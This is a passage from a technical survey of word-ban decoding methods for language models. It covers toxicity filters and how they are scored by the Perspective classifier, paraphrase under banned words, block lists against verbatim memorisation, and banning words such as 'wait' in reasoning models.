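PPLM's figures are not directly comparable with the word filter's. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so the researchers drew only 10 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, a 0.49 chance of at least one toxic continuation in 10 attempts would become 0.81 in 25, no better than the word filter. Prompts differ in risk, so the true figure is between 0.49 and 0.81. On non-toxic prompts, the same calculation gives at most 0.37, still below the filter's 0.43. PPLM also ran on a larger version of GPT-2 with different sampling settings.

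Scoring each prompt by the worst of 25 continuations also makes the filter look weaker than it would for a single continuation. If all toxic prompts carried the same risk, the fall from 0.88 to 0.81 would mean that the toxic share of individual continuations fell from 8.1% to 6.4%, or by about a fifth. This conversion is rough, but the drop of a fifth is probably a better guide to what one reader would notice than the drop of seven percentage points.

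None of the methods reliably prevented toxic language. For 327 prompts, every model in the study, including the steered versions, produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or higher for toxicity. Some of these prompts were harmless in themselves but ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

### Swearing fell much more than threats

In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) repeated the test on GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They reported six kinds of toxic language separately, which shows what the filter removed in more detail than a single toxicity score. They banned 403 words and used the 1,225 prompts for which all five unaltered models in the earlier study had produced text with a toxicity score of at least 0.9. The table gives the share of continuations that Perspective rated as showing each kind.

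| Attribute | Unaltered | With 403 words banned | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | 51.1% | 31.5% | 38% |
| Sexually explicit | 36.1% | 22.8% | 37% |
| Profanity | 53.5% | 34.8% | 35% |
| Toxicity | 61.1% | 44.5% | 27% |
| Identity attack | 18.2% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Threat | 16.2% | 15.4% | 5% |

The word ban barely reduced threats because people make them with ordinary words. In one example, GPT2-XL continued a police report by repeating "I'm going to kill you", and Perspective gave it a 99.2% probability of being a threat. A list of obscenities contains none of those words. The drop from 16.2% to 15.4% is about ten continuations out of 1,225, which could easily be chance.

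More surprisingly, a third of the continuations still counted as profane. Some probably contained swear words that weren't on the list, or listed words that were spelled or split into tokens in an unusual way. The classifier may have misjudged others. Perspective rated one continuation 94.9% likely to be sexually explicit when it only described putting a semen sample in a glass tube for a laboratory device.

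The developers of C4, a large collection of web text used as training data, also used this list to remove pages that contained listed words. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and gave it the prompts from the GPT-2 test. Without a prompt, its chance of producing toxic text was 0.16, about half of GPT-2's. With a toxic prompt, it was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for GPT-2. The two models differ in other ways, but removing those pages didn't stop the model from continuing in the tone of a toxic prompt.

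Filtering finished text did much better by the same measure. Welbl and colleagues let the model write up to four continuations and kept the first one that a separate classifier rated as clean, or the cleanest of the four if none passed. This lowered the figure from 0.87 to 0.31 for toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.05 for non-toxic ones. Unlike a word list, the classifier scores the whole continuation, although it was trained on the same kind of online comments as Jigsaw's Perspective.

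### Why a hard ban makes perplexity infinite

Neither Gehman and colleagues nor Schick and colleagues report a perplexity for the word filter. Both measured perplexity on existing human writing, using the probability that the altered model assigns to each token. The filter sets the probability of every listed word to zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single listed word makes the perplexity of the whole text infinite, however well the model predicts everything else.

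Vocabulary shifting never sets a word's probability to zero, so the model's perplexity stays finite and can be compared before and after. It raised GPT-2's perplexity on web text from 18.0 to 19.0. A hard ban makes perplexity infinite on any text that contains a banned word. Researchers can instead have a second, unaltered model score the text that the filtered model writes, but this measures how predictable that output is rather than how well the filtered model predicts existing text.

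### Lowering a word only where it is toxic

Schick and colleagues proposed self-debiasing as an alternative to a fixed list. The software runs the model twice at each step, once on the text as it stands and once with an introduction such as "The following text contains a threat:". The introduction makes threatening words more likely, so the words that gain probability are the ones to penalise. Write p(w) for a token's ordinary probability, p′(w) for its probability after the introduction, and Δ for p(w) − p′(w). The software multiplies p(w) by

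1 if Δ ≥ 0

e^(λΔ) if Δ < 0

and rescales the results to sum to one. The constant λ sets the strength. In the experiments the multiplier never went below 0.01, so this is a soft ban that the software recalculates for each context.

We can apply this to the "Only a true" example, with an introduction that announces rude language. The probabilities are again invented, and λ is 10.

| Next token | Ordinary | After the introduction | Multiplier | Final |
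|---|---|---|---|---|
| " idiot" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| " fool" | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| " genius" | 0.20 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.33 |
| " friend" | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.24 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.16 |

Self-debiasing lowers the chance of an insult from 0.55 to 0.27, while banning only " idiot" lowers it to 0.36. Self-debiasing also makes " fool" less likely without anyone having to list it. In the question about Prince Myshkin, " Idiot" would presumably have a probability of about 0.99 with or without the introduction, so the model would still give the right answer.

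The method is weaker against rare words because Δ is the difference between two probabilities, not their ratio. A word whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 becomes ten times as likely, but at λ = 10 its multiplier is 0.91. The software must also run the model on an extra text for each kind of language it is meant to avoid.

On the 1,225 prompts, self-debiasing with λ = 10 was about as effective as the word filter. It lowered the average over the six attributes from 39.4% to 28.8%, compared with 27.2% for the filter. But it reduced threats to 11.3%, compared with 15.4% for the filter. With λ = 100, the average was 17.6% and threats were 6.7%, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 21.4. Combining the filter with λ = 10 lowered the average to 22.2%, so each method catches some text that the other misses.

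Schick and colleagues introduced the text as toxic and then penalised the words that this made more likely. They chose this approach partly because the models of the time handled negation badly, so a plain instruction to avoid threats might not have worked.

### A larger effect on Llama 2, and a larger cost

In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported a much stronger result for the same 403 words. The paper is mainly about SASA, another method that depends on context. SASA uses labelled comments to find a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the model's internal representations. During generation, it raises the logits of tokens that would move the text towards the non-toxic side, and a parameter β sets how strongly it does so.

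The researchers then added the word filter to SASA on Llama-2-7b. They generated 25 continuations for each of the same 1,225 difficult prompts. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

| β | Toxic rate, SASA only | With word filter | Perplexity, SASA only | With word filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.942 | 0.495 | 5.72 | 14.15 |
| 100 | 0.569 | 0.121 | 7.03 | 18.84 |
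| 500 | 0.447 | 0.080 | 7.20 | 19.66 |

Ko and colleagues did not test the filter without SASA. Their closest test is β = 10, where SASA does little. The toxic rate there was 0.495, compared with 0.974 for the unaltered model, and perplexity rose from the unaltered model's 5.28. Most of both changes therefore probably comes from the filter.

Llama-2-70b, a larger model with no ban, calculated these perplexities from the generated text. A ban should raise perplexity somewhat even if the writing is good, since a swear word is often the most predictable continuation of a prompt full of swearing. But the increase from 5.72 to 14.15 is too large for one unexpected word to explain. Over 20 tokens, it makes a continuation about 70 million times less probable, so several tokens must have become much less likely, unless a few very bad texts pulled up the average.

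In the swear-word test by Ahmed and colleagues, the stepwise ban on Llama 3 8B hardly changed perplexity and lowered toxicity far less than Ko and colleagues' filter did. The prompts and possibly the perplexity calculations differed, which may explain part of the gap. The two tests may also have handled words with several tokens differently. Ko and colleagues say only that their filter sets the sampling probability of banned words to zero. If their software banned every token of each listed word, it would also have blocked many harmless words, which would lower both toxicity and fluency.

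### A classifier that relies on swear words

All of these toxicity figures come from Perspective, which Gehman and colleagues warned could be biased towards "lexical cues", meaning individual words such as slurs. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) also reports criticism that Perspective relies heavily on swear words and so raises many false alarms. A word filter removes the words that Perspective relies on, so these figures may overstate how much the filter reduces toxicity.

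Banning swear words can lower measured toxicity without making replies any better for the people reading them. For example, a classifier might flag 95 of 100 hostile replies that contain swear words, but only 50 of 100 equally hostile replies that the model writes in cleaner words under a ban. Friendly replies that contain a swear word also distort the result, because removing a harmless word counts as an improvement.

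The bias also affects the comparison between methods. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective's scores to choose the clean documents for further training and to label the documents for vocabulary shifting. Unlike the word filter, both methods were trained using the same classifier that later scored their output. Perspective's scores therefore probably exaggerate both the filter's benefit over plain GPT-2 and further training's lead over the filter.

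Human ratings provide a partial check on Perspective's scores. Three of the researchers behind the GPT-2 test rated 100 of its outputs and agreed with Perspective on 80%. Schick and colleagues had three people rate each continuation of 100 difficult prompts. The raters found 39% of GPT2-XL's ordinary continuations toxic, while Perspective flagged 69%. With self-debiasing at its strongest setting, the figures were 20% and 31%. Toxicity therefore fell by about half on both measures, though Perspective's figures were higher. The raters did not judge any text from the word filter, so this check does not cover the list itself.

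Welbl and colleagues found that the classifier becomes less reliable as the text gets cleaner. After strong measures against toxicity, human raters judged most continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be harmless. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30% of continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Ending continuations after 20 tokens also caused mistakes, because it can cut a harmless word down to "ass". No list of swear words could remove false alarms like these, so part of the 81% that remained in the GPT-2 test may not have been toxic.

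### Newer evaluations and the end of Perspective

Perspective is still available in October 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. One of their main complaints is that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored the prompts from the GPT-2 test in 2023, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Results from different years are therefore hard to compare, and the gap between GPT-2's 88% and the 38% that Ahmed and colleagues measured for Llama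 3 may come partly from changes in the classifier. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat the old tests exactly. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts, which will help people study the classifier but can't be used to score new output.

*aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, still includes the old test, which uses the toxic prompts with Perspective as the judge. In the same year, *Lost in Moderation* (2025) compared commercial moderation services and found that Perspective and Microsoft's service did worst on implicit hate speech, which often contains no obvious trigger word. A list of slurs does not block the same meaning expressed in other words, and a classifier that misses such text would not count it against the list.

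Some researchers now use a language model as the judge. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), the judge receives a written policy that covers coded language and false claims about a group. The policy exempts academic discussion and quotation for analysis, which can use listed words harmlessly. A swear-word filter that only changes the vocabulary should be less likely to score well with such a judge. But the judge may have weaknesses too. The study challenges its verdicts, for example by claiming that an experienced content moderator reached the opposite conclusion.

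These newer evaluations test models and classifiers, and the most recent model in the word-list tests above is Llama 3 8B, from 2024. A model trained to be a polite assistant can still write toxic text when given hostile prompts. Ko and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 89% of the difficult prompts. SASA at its strongest lowered this to 17%. Ko and colleagues did not try the word list on that model.

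## Paraphrase: saying the banned thing in other words

A ban on 403 obscene words barely reduced threats in the GPT2-XL test, because people make threats with ordinary words. The argument behind that result applies to many other lists:

- The harm of a text lies in what it says.
- There are many ways to say most things.
- A ban moves probability to the model's next most likely wordings, which often mean the same.
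- So a list of banned words does not remove the meaning.

Each premise is often true, but each has exceptions, and those exceptions largely decide where a word list is worth using.

### When the word itself is the harm

We can test whether the harm lies in the meaning by asking whether an accurate paraphrase would be just as bad. A death threat is just as frightening when reworded. But a slur expresses contempt that a neutral name for the same group does not. Using the neutral name instead removes most of the harm if the sentence is otherwise inoffensive, though not if the rest of the sentence is hostile.

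A private name is another exception. Suppose a court forbids newspapers to name a witness, and one newspaper uses a language model to summarise trials. If the name is on a block list, the model may write "the witness" instead, which refers to the same person without telling strangers who that is. But the list blocks only the name, so the model could still mention a job and a village that together identify the witness.

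Overused words such as "delve" also belong here, since readers object to the word rather than the idea. A list works in all these cases if it covers every form of the word, which is harder in a language like Czech than in English.

Some content can hardly be worded any other way. A phone number has no synonym, so software can keep it out of the text by searching for the complete number and backtracking when it appears. Most sentences, though, are easy to reword.

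### Banning words to produce paraphrases

Translation researchers have used this on purpose. In *PARABANK*, Hu, Rudinger and colleagues (2019) built a large collection of English paraphrases from Czech sentences that already had an English translation. They banned one or more words of that translation and had a neural network translate the Czech again, so that it had to express the same content differently.

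| Existing translation | Banned | New translation |
|---|---|---|
| This myth involves three misconceptions. | "misconceptions" | This myth has three false ideas. |
| How often do earthquakes occur? | "occur" | How often are earthquakes happening? |
| How often do earthquakes occur? | "occur", "often" | What frequency do earthquakes happen? |
| It didn't mean anything, okay? | "okay" and the forms of "mean" | It was nothing, all right? |

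With a French collection added, the method produced about four paraphrases for each of 79.5 million English sentences.

For 400 of the Czech sentences, online workers rated from 0 to 100 how similar the results were in meaning to the existing translations. The table also gives the share of sentences the workers found both grammatical and meaningful, and the overlap in wording, measured with a version of BLEU.

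| Words banned | Similarity in meaning | Grammatical and meaningful | Overlap in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 81.8% | 34.1 |
| One | 76.1 | 76.5% | 26.9 |
| Three | 66.7 | 65.5% | 14.7 |

Banning three words cut the overlap in wording by more than half, but reduced the similarity in meaning by only a sixth. Similarity in meaning fell most for short sentences, from 76.6 to 59.9 for those of about five tokens. This is presumably because a short sentence has few other words to carry the meaning.

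These figures probably make paraphrasing look easier than it is under an ordinary block list. Hu and colleagues ranked the eligible words in each sentence by how common they were, and the two bans in the table removed words from the common end. "Misconceptions" is harder to replace than "work" or "for". The network also had the Czech sentence as input throughout, which fixed the meaning. The translation software compared several partial sentences at once, so it could choose a construction that didn't need the banned word.

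Hu and colleagues also trained a network to rewrite English sentences directly, but its rewrites can change the meaning. For "Hey, it's nothing to be ashamed of", it produced "Oh, hey, it's no big deal", which is close, and "Hey, there's nothing you can do about it", which has a different meaning.

### Taboo: does the meaning survive a ban?

The game of Taboo tests more directly what a chat model does when it can't use its preferred words. One player describes a target word without using a few closely related words, and another player guesses the target. The July 2026 study *Don't Say It!* had two open-weight models write descriptions of up to 30 words for 194 cards from an Italian edition. The models were gemma-3-4b-it, a small chat model from Google, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which ran with and without reasoning.

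The researchers compared five conditions:

- **No rule.** The prompt asked for a description and did not mention forbidden words.
- **Prompt.** The prompt listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root.
- **Static stem ban.** Before generation, the software reduced each forbidden word to its stem. It then set the probability of every token to zero if the token began with the stem or the stem began with the token.
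- **Backtracking.** The software backtracked whenever the model finished a word whose stem matched a forbidden one.
- **Steering.** The software changed Gemma's internal state, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks the state down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers ran Gemma on the Italian for "The forbidden word is …" and picked the feature that responded most strongly to each forbidden word. During generation, the software pushed the state away from the average direction of those features.

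A description passed if it contained no forbidden word, no word with the same stem and not the target itself.

| | Gemma | gpt-oss, no reasoning | gpt-oss, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Static stem ban | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Steering | 55.7% | – | – |

The two bans almost eliminated the forbidden words. Most of the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the target, which was neither on the list nor prohibited in the prompt. Without reasoning, gpt-oss included the target in 17.5% of its descriptions under either ban, compared with 3.1% under the prompt.

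The bans may not have caused most of that difference. The figure was already 12.9% with no rule, and it is unclear from the study whether the prompt named the forbidden words in the ban conditions. If it didn't, the bans added only about nine leaks in 194 cards, and the figure under the prompt may be low because the list made the purpose of the game clearer.

The static ban also blocked far more than the rules required. For *accipicchia*, an Italian exclamation of surprise, the card forbids the phrase *per la miseria*. The software treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as forbidden stems and blocked 2,171 tokens, including the one for *larghezza* ("width"). On average, it blocked 469 tokens per card. This is under 0.2% of Gemma's 262,145-token vocabulary, but losing a few common function words can disrupt nearly every sentence. Backtracking blocked no tokens in advance, and none of the descriptions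 Gemma wrote with it contained a forbidden word or stem.

Eight people then read descriptions of 80 of the cards and tried to guess the targets. They guessed correctly for 38% of the descriptions written under a ban, 31% of the steered ones and 23% of the prompted ones. The figure for bans appears to combine the static ban and backtracking. The researchers suggest that a ban pushes the model towards less obvious but more precise wording, while an instruction makes it too cautious, so it leaves out useful details.

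The sample is too small to settle whether a ban works better than a prompt. The percentages match 24 correct guesses out of 63 under a ban and 15 out of 64 under a prompt. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Averaged over the models, about 10% of descriptions under a ban contained the target, compared with 2% under a prompt. If the researchers left those descriptions in the guessing test, they could account for up to half of the gap. Steering is hard to compare with either method because many steered descriptions still contained forbidden words that would help a guesser.

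The guessing rates are also low compared with those for human descriptions. People guessed 85% of the targets when other people wrote the descriptions with time to think, and 95% when the descriptions were spontaneous. Some of the models' descriptions lost the meaning completely. Under a ban, Gemma described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear. The researchers flagged 25 of 160 descriptions across all conditions as inappropriate. In these cases, the model's next most likely words did not mean the same as the forbidden ones.

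We can't use the human test to measure how much meaning the bans removed, because it includes no figure for descriptions written without a rule. The study's automatic test, which includes one, counted how often the target's first token was among a model's ten most likely guesses. The table gives the results for Gemma's descriptions.

| | Gemma guessing | gpt-oss guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 24.7% | 9.3% |
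| Static stem ban | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Backtracking | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Prompt | 11.3% | 3.6% |

By this measure, between two thirds and nine tenths of the guessable descriptions remained guessable under a ban. That is a large share, given that each card forbids the most helpful words. The ratios are rough, however, because both models guess poorly.

A more capable model would probably find better paraphrases than these two, so a ban would remove less of the meaning. But in Taboo the model has to convey a particular idea, while a chat model that is banned from using an insult may simply write something friendlier.

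### Copies with a few words changed

Paraphrase can be less of a problem when a list is meant to prevent copyright infringement. The law protects an author's wording but not the facts in the text, so a sufficiently different paraphrase would be a good result. But a ban on exact copies often leads to a near-copy, which the law also covers.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a very large block list to stop a model from repeating its training text word for word. The list contained every sequence of ten tokens that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, the 825-gigabyte text collection used to train the GPT-Neo models. Like the `bad_words` setting in vLLM, the software blocked any token that would complete a listed sequence. A lookup structure called a Bloom filter stored the list in 1.6 gigabytes.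 The filter recognizes every listed sequence, but it also wrongly flags about 1% of unlisted ones.

The researchers gave the models 50 tokens of a training text and let them write the next 50. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 of the test passages exactly when it ran without the list, but only four with it. Those four were too rare in the training data to be on the list.

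Many of the new continuations were still close to the originals. Their similarity averaged about 60 out of 100 BLEU points for every model size, and the researchers regarded anything above 75 as clear copying. The continuations could stay this close because a copy passes the filter if every run of ten tokens contains at least one change. Five changes are enough for 50 tokens, leaving the other 45 identical, and most continuations needed fewer than five.

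The models made these changes without being asked to disguise the text. The software took the most probable token still allowed, so "Wildlife" became "Wildife", "claim" became "claims" and "said" became "answered". After "The book is divided into three", the filter ruled out "sections" and "parts", and the model wrote "categories". "Wildife" is the same word misspelled, while "answered" and "categories" are true paraphrases.

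The closest copies were often lists of numbers or repetitive text, which few authors would want to protect. The filter also blocked harmless text, since any common phrase of ten tokens could be on the list. This overblocking was worst outside English, because GPT-Neo's vocabulary splits non-English words into many tokens. In one Russian test set, 43% of all ten-token sequences in the correct answers would have triggered the filter.

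Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, tested the same kind of filter on Llama 2 chat models with news articles and books, and measured similarity to the original in eight ways. The table gives each method's win rate on news, which is the chance that its output was less similar to the original than the output of another method picked at random. A win rate ranks the methods but does not measure the share of copies removed.

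| | No protection | Instruction not to copy | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, article in the prompt | 25.4% | 59.1% | 45.7% |
| 70B model, article in the prompt | 15.9% | 28.4% | 62.8% |
| 7B model, article memorised | 19.6% | 54.1% | 24.8% |

The filter helped when the article was in the prompt, but had little effect when the model had memorised it through extra training. It worked better against exact matches than near-copies. Wei and colleagues found that the model kept copying by adding small misspellings, spaces and line breaks. *SCOPE* (2025) also lists paraphrases and minor edits as weaknesses of this filter.

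It also removed some facts it should have kept. With the article in the prompt, scores on questions about the blocked articles fell from 53.9 to 47.3 for the 7B model and from 59.5 to 51.4 for the 70B model. On articles that were not blocked, scores fell by only about two points.

### Newer methods that do not rely on a list

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, replace the list with a second model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. If p(w) is the main model's probability for a token and s(w) is the second model's, the software samples from a distribution proportional to

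s(w)^a × p(w)^(1−a)

where a is between 0 and 1. It chooses a at each step to keep the total Kullback-Leibler divergence from the second model within a fixed budget. The budget is smaller from the start if the prompt itself looks memorised.

Suppose only two words are possible, and the next word of a novel has probability 0.99 in the main model and 0.05 in the second. With a = 0.5, its new probability is 0.70. Over 20 such steps in a row, the chance of copying all 20 words falls from 82% to less than 0.1%. Changing one word in ten doesn't avoid this drop, because a model that wasn't trained on the novel gives the other nine words probabilities just as low.

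In tests with passages from 16 copyrighted novels, the method reduced the gap in copying between the main model and the second one by up to 75%. The six measures used to calculate that figure all compare wording, so they would not detect a close retelling of the plot.

In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) measured copying and retelling separately. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on five classic novels until it had memorised much of them, then tried three defences, none of which was a block list. The first subtracted the logits of a small model specialised in the novels, which works like a context-dependent soft ban. It lowered the average share of a passage copied word for word from 26% to 19–20%.

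Training the model with DPO to avoid copying reduced that share to 0.2%, but 58% of its answers to ordinary factual questions about the books became repetitive loops of paraphrase. On Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, the same training caused such problems in only 10–14% of answers.

The remaining defence was the most effective against retelling. It used a classifier to check the model's internal state before the model began to answer, and replaced the answer with a refusal if the model seemed about to reproduce a book. Only one of 200 answers about events in the novels was then too similar in meaning to the original passage, mainly because the defence refused 84% of those questions. Alshehyari and colleagues describe finding a more selective way to prevent retelling as an open problem.

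## Banning "wait": what happens to a reasoning model's self-checks

Before answering, reasoning models often write "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively" and then recheck a step or try another approach. If the word causes the recheck, banning it should stop the recheck, but if it is only a sign, the model should still recheck using other words, as it often finds other words for a banned insult. In tests on open-weight models, the models mostly kept checking, but their reasoning got shorter. Strong models lost little accuracy on maths, while several smaller ones lost a lot.

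### A ban on 17 words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, call their ban NoWait. To make the list, they ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 32 times on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems for strong high-school students. They divided the working at blank lines and picked out the most frequent words, presumably those that opened a new paragraph. They mention 15 words but print 17:

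- hesitation: "wait", "hmm", "oh", "ah", "maybe"
- contrast: "but", "however"
- checking: "check", "double-check", "verify", "again"
- alternatives: "alternatively", "alternative", "another", "other"
- "now" and "any"

For each model, the software then searched the vocabulary for every token that contained one of these words and gave it a large negative logit. This search also catches unrelated words, such as the researchers' example "Ohio", which contains "oh", so they removed unreasonable matches by hand. The rule would also catch "many", "against" and "distribution". One of their transcripts contains "know", so it was presumably another exception.

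They ran each test five times and counted an answer as wrong if the model had not finished its reasoning after 32,768 tokens. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the change in length in brackets. AMC 2023 is an easier competition with 40 questions.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +4.3 (−30%) | −2.0 (−16%) | +1.3 (−31%) | – |
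| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +6.0 (−29%) | −0.7 (−26%) | +3.3 (−23%) | – |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.8 (−13%) | +2.0 (−16%) | −2.2 (−14%) | −6.1 (−15%) |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.8 (−29%) | −5.3 (−23%) | −16.7 (−18%) | −4.8 (−16%) |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.0 (−38%) | −4.7 (−22%) | −14.6 (−15%) | −5.4 (−20%) |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.8 (−44%) | −4.7 (−23%) | −13.3 (−32%) | +22.7 (−47%) |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | +0.5 (−19%) | −8.7 (−34%) | −11.3 (−38%) | −11.3 (−26%) |
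| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −1.0 (−10%) | −8.0 (−7%) | −8.7 (−40%) | −8.2 (−4%) |

For the first three models, no AIME change is larger than one problem out of 30. Their developers trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The other five are distilled models, which learn by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. On AIME 2025 they lost between 9 and 17 points. (The gain of 22.7 points for Qwen3-4B on GPQA is probably an error, since it would put the smallest Qwen3 model well above the largest.)

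Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the form of the reasoning they imitated, so removing the words disrupts their reasoning. That is plausible, but the comparison within the Qwen3 family is weaker than it looks. The only model trained with reinforcement learning, the 32B, is also the largest. Without a ban, it scored only 66.7% on AIME 2025, while the 14B and 8B models scored 78.0% and 74.6%. With the ban, all three scored between 60% and 64.4%, so the 32B model lost less partly because it started lower.

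Skipping the reasoning lowers accuracy much more than banning these words does. QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2025 fell from 66.7% to 40.0% when its prompt included a statement that it had already finished thinking.

The ban was less successful on questions about images. Accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 7.3 points, while the models' reasoning became 21% to 60% shorter. The largest drop was for Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking on the EMMA-mini test, from 34.8% to 27.5%. QvQ-72B-Preview lost 1.9 points on one of two video tests and stayed level on the other. The researchers' claim that the ban does not compromise the models therefore holds best for maths.

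### "Hold on" in place of "wait"

The published transcripts show how checking continues under the ban. In one, Qwen3-32B solves two equations and finds that x + y = 36. It then writes "Hold on, before finalizing answer" and tests the result in both equations. After that it writes "BUT hold on" and gives a second solution under the words "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH". The list includes "but" and "alternative", yet the model could still write both in capitals. Without the ban, the model worked through essentially the same algebra about five times, so here the ban mainly removed repetition.

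In another transcript, QvQ-72B-Preview switches languages in the middle of English sentences. It writes the Chinese words for "any" and "another", and the Spanish word for "other", "otros". All three English words were banned.

This second transcript also shows a loss that the accuracy figures don't measure. The question was how a pendulum's energy changes, ignoring friction, after someone adds an object to the experiment. The unaltered model used 2,119 tokens and justified its answer by the conservation of energy. With the ban, it described the video for 445 tokens and then gave the same correct answer without any argument. Wang, Feng and colleagues call the shorter version more straightforward, but a reader couldn't tell whether the answer was a guess.

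### Asking the model to avoid the words

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, directly tested whether self-checking depends on words like "wait". Their list of 31 words includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also "I", "we", "let" and "using". They compared two ways of suppressing these words. One was a prompt that asked for formal language without them. The other was a token ban that blocked whichever token would complete a listed word, as `bad_words` does in vLLM.

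The experiments used two small distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B. BIG-Bench Hard is a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer.

| | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no ban | 28.0% | 7.7% | 15.1% | 78.6% |
| 1.5B, prompt | 33.1% | 9.4% | 6.7% | 78.2% |
| 1.5B, token ban | 28.5% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 75.6% |
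| 7B, no ban | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| 7B, prompt | 61.6% | 32.7% | 23.3% | 87.7% |
| 7B, token ban | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |

The results are mixed, though the token ban helped the 7B model on three of the four tests. It helped more when the model had 16 attempts at each problem, raising the chance of at least one correct answer on an AIME problem from 48.1% to 58.8%. A user who can't tell which of the 16 answers is right gains less than that increase suggests.

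To see whether any word ban would have the same effect, Yu and colleagues also banned random words and words about as frequent as the reflection words. Banning the reflection words gave a higher score in every comparison. But the other lists included words such as "that", "from", "number" and "total", which are hard to avoid in a maths solution, so the comparison may show only that reflection words such as "hmm" are easier to do without.

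GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each answer contained a check, such as a recalculation or a second method. Under the token ban, the 7B model still checked its work in a large share of answers. On GSM8K, almost all the answers that contained a check without the ban still contained one with it. In one answer under the ban, the model writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding", then rereads the problem and corrects itself.

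The prompt had nearly the opposite effect. On GSM8K, it removed the checks from many of the 7B model's answers, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points, compared with 1.7 under the token ban. But on MMLU-Pro, it sometimes made "wait" more frequent.

These findings depend on an automated judge. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited, Not Invented* that when such a judge measures how often a model revises its work, it can produce trends opposite to those in human labels. The transcripts from both studies don't have this problem, but they are single examples.

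### Why the two studies disagree about distilled models

Wang, Feng and colleagues conclude that distilled models can't reason properly without "wait", but Yu and colleagues, who tested only distilled models, conclude that such words are often unnecessary. The two studies overlap only in testing R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, where they got opposite results.

| | Wang, Feng and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
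|---|---|---|
| Listed words | 17, including "check", "verify" and "but" | 31, including "I", "we" and "let" |
| Tokens blocked | Every token containing a listed word | The token that completes a listed word |
| Length limit | 32,768 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Accuracy without the ban | 34.7% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy with the ban | 26.7% | 23.4% |

The length limit is probably the main reason. In the first study, the unaltered model wrote 7,755 tokens per problem on average, nearly twice the limit in the second. Many of its answers in the second study must have been cut off, so a ban that shortens the reasoning could raise the score just by letting more answers finish.

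NoWait blocks "check", "verify", "but" and "another", which are ordinary ways to begin a check. The longer list allows all four, so it removes fewer of the words the model needs to begin one.

Chance may also play a part, since a gain of 1.8 points is about half a problem out of 30. The loss under NoWait is better supported because all five distilled models did worse on both AIME tests. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) also criticises NoWait for disrupting reasoning, and proposes a method that doesn't ban the words. When the model writes "Wait" or "Alternatively", the software checks whether the reasoning so far is enough for the model to stop.

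### Making the model switch less often

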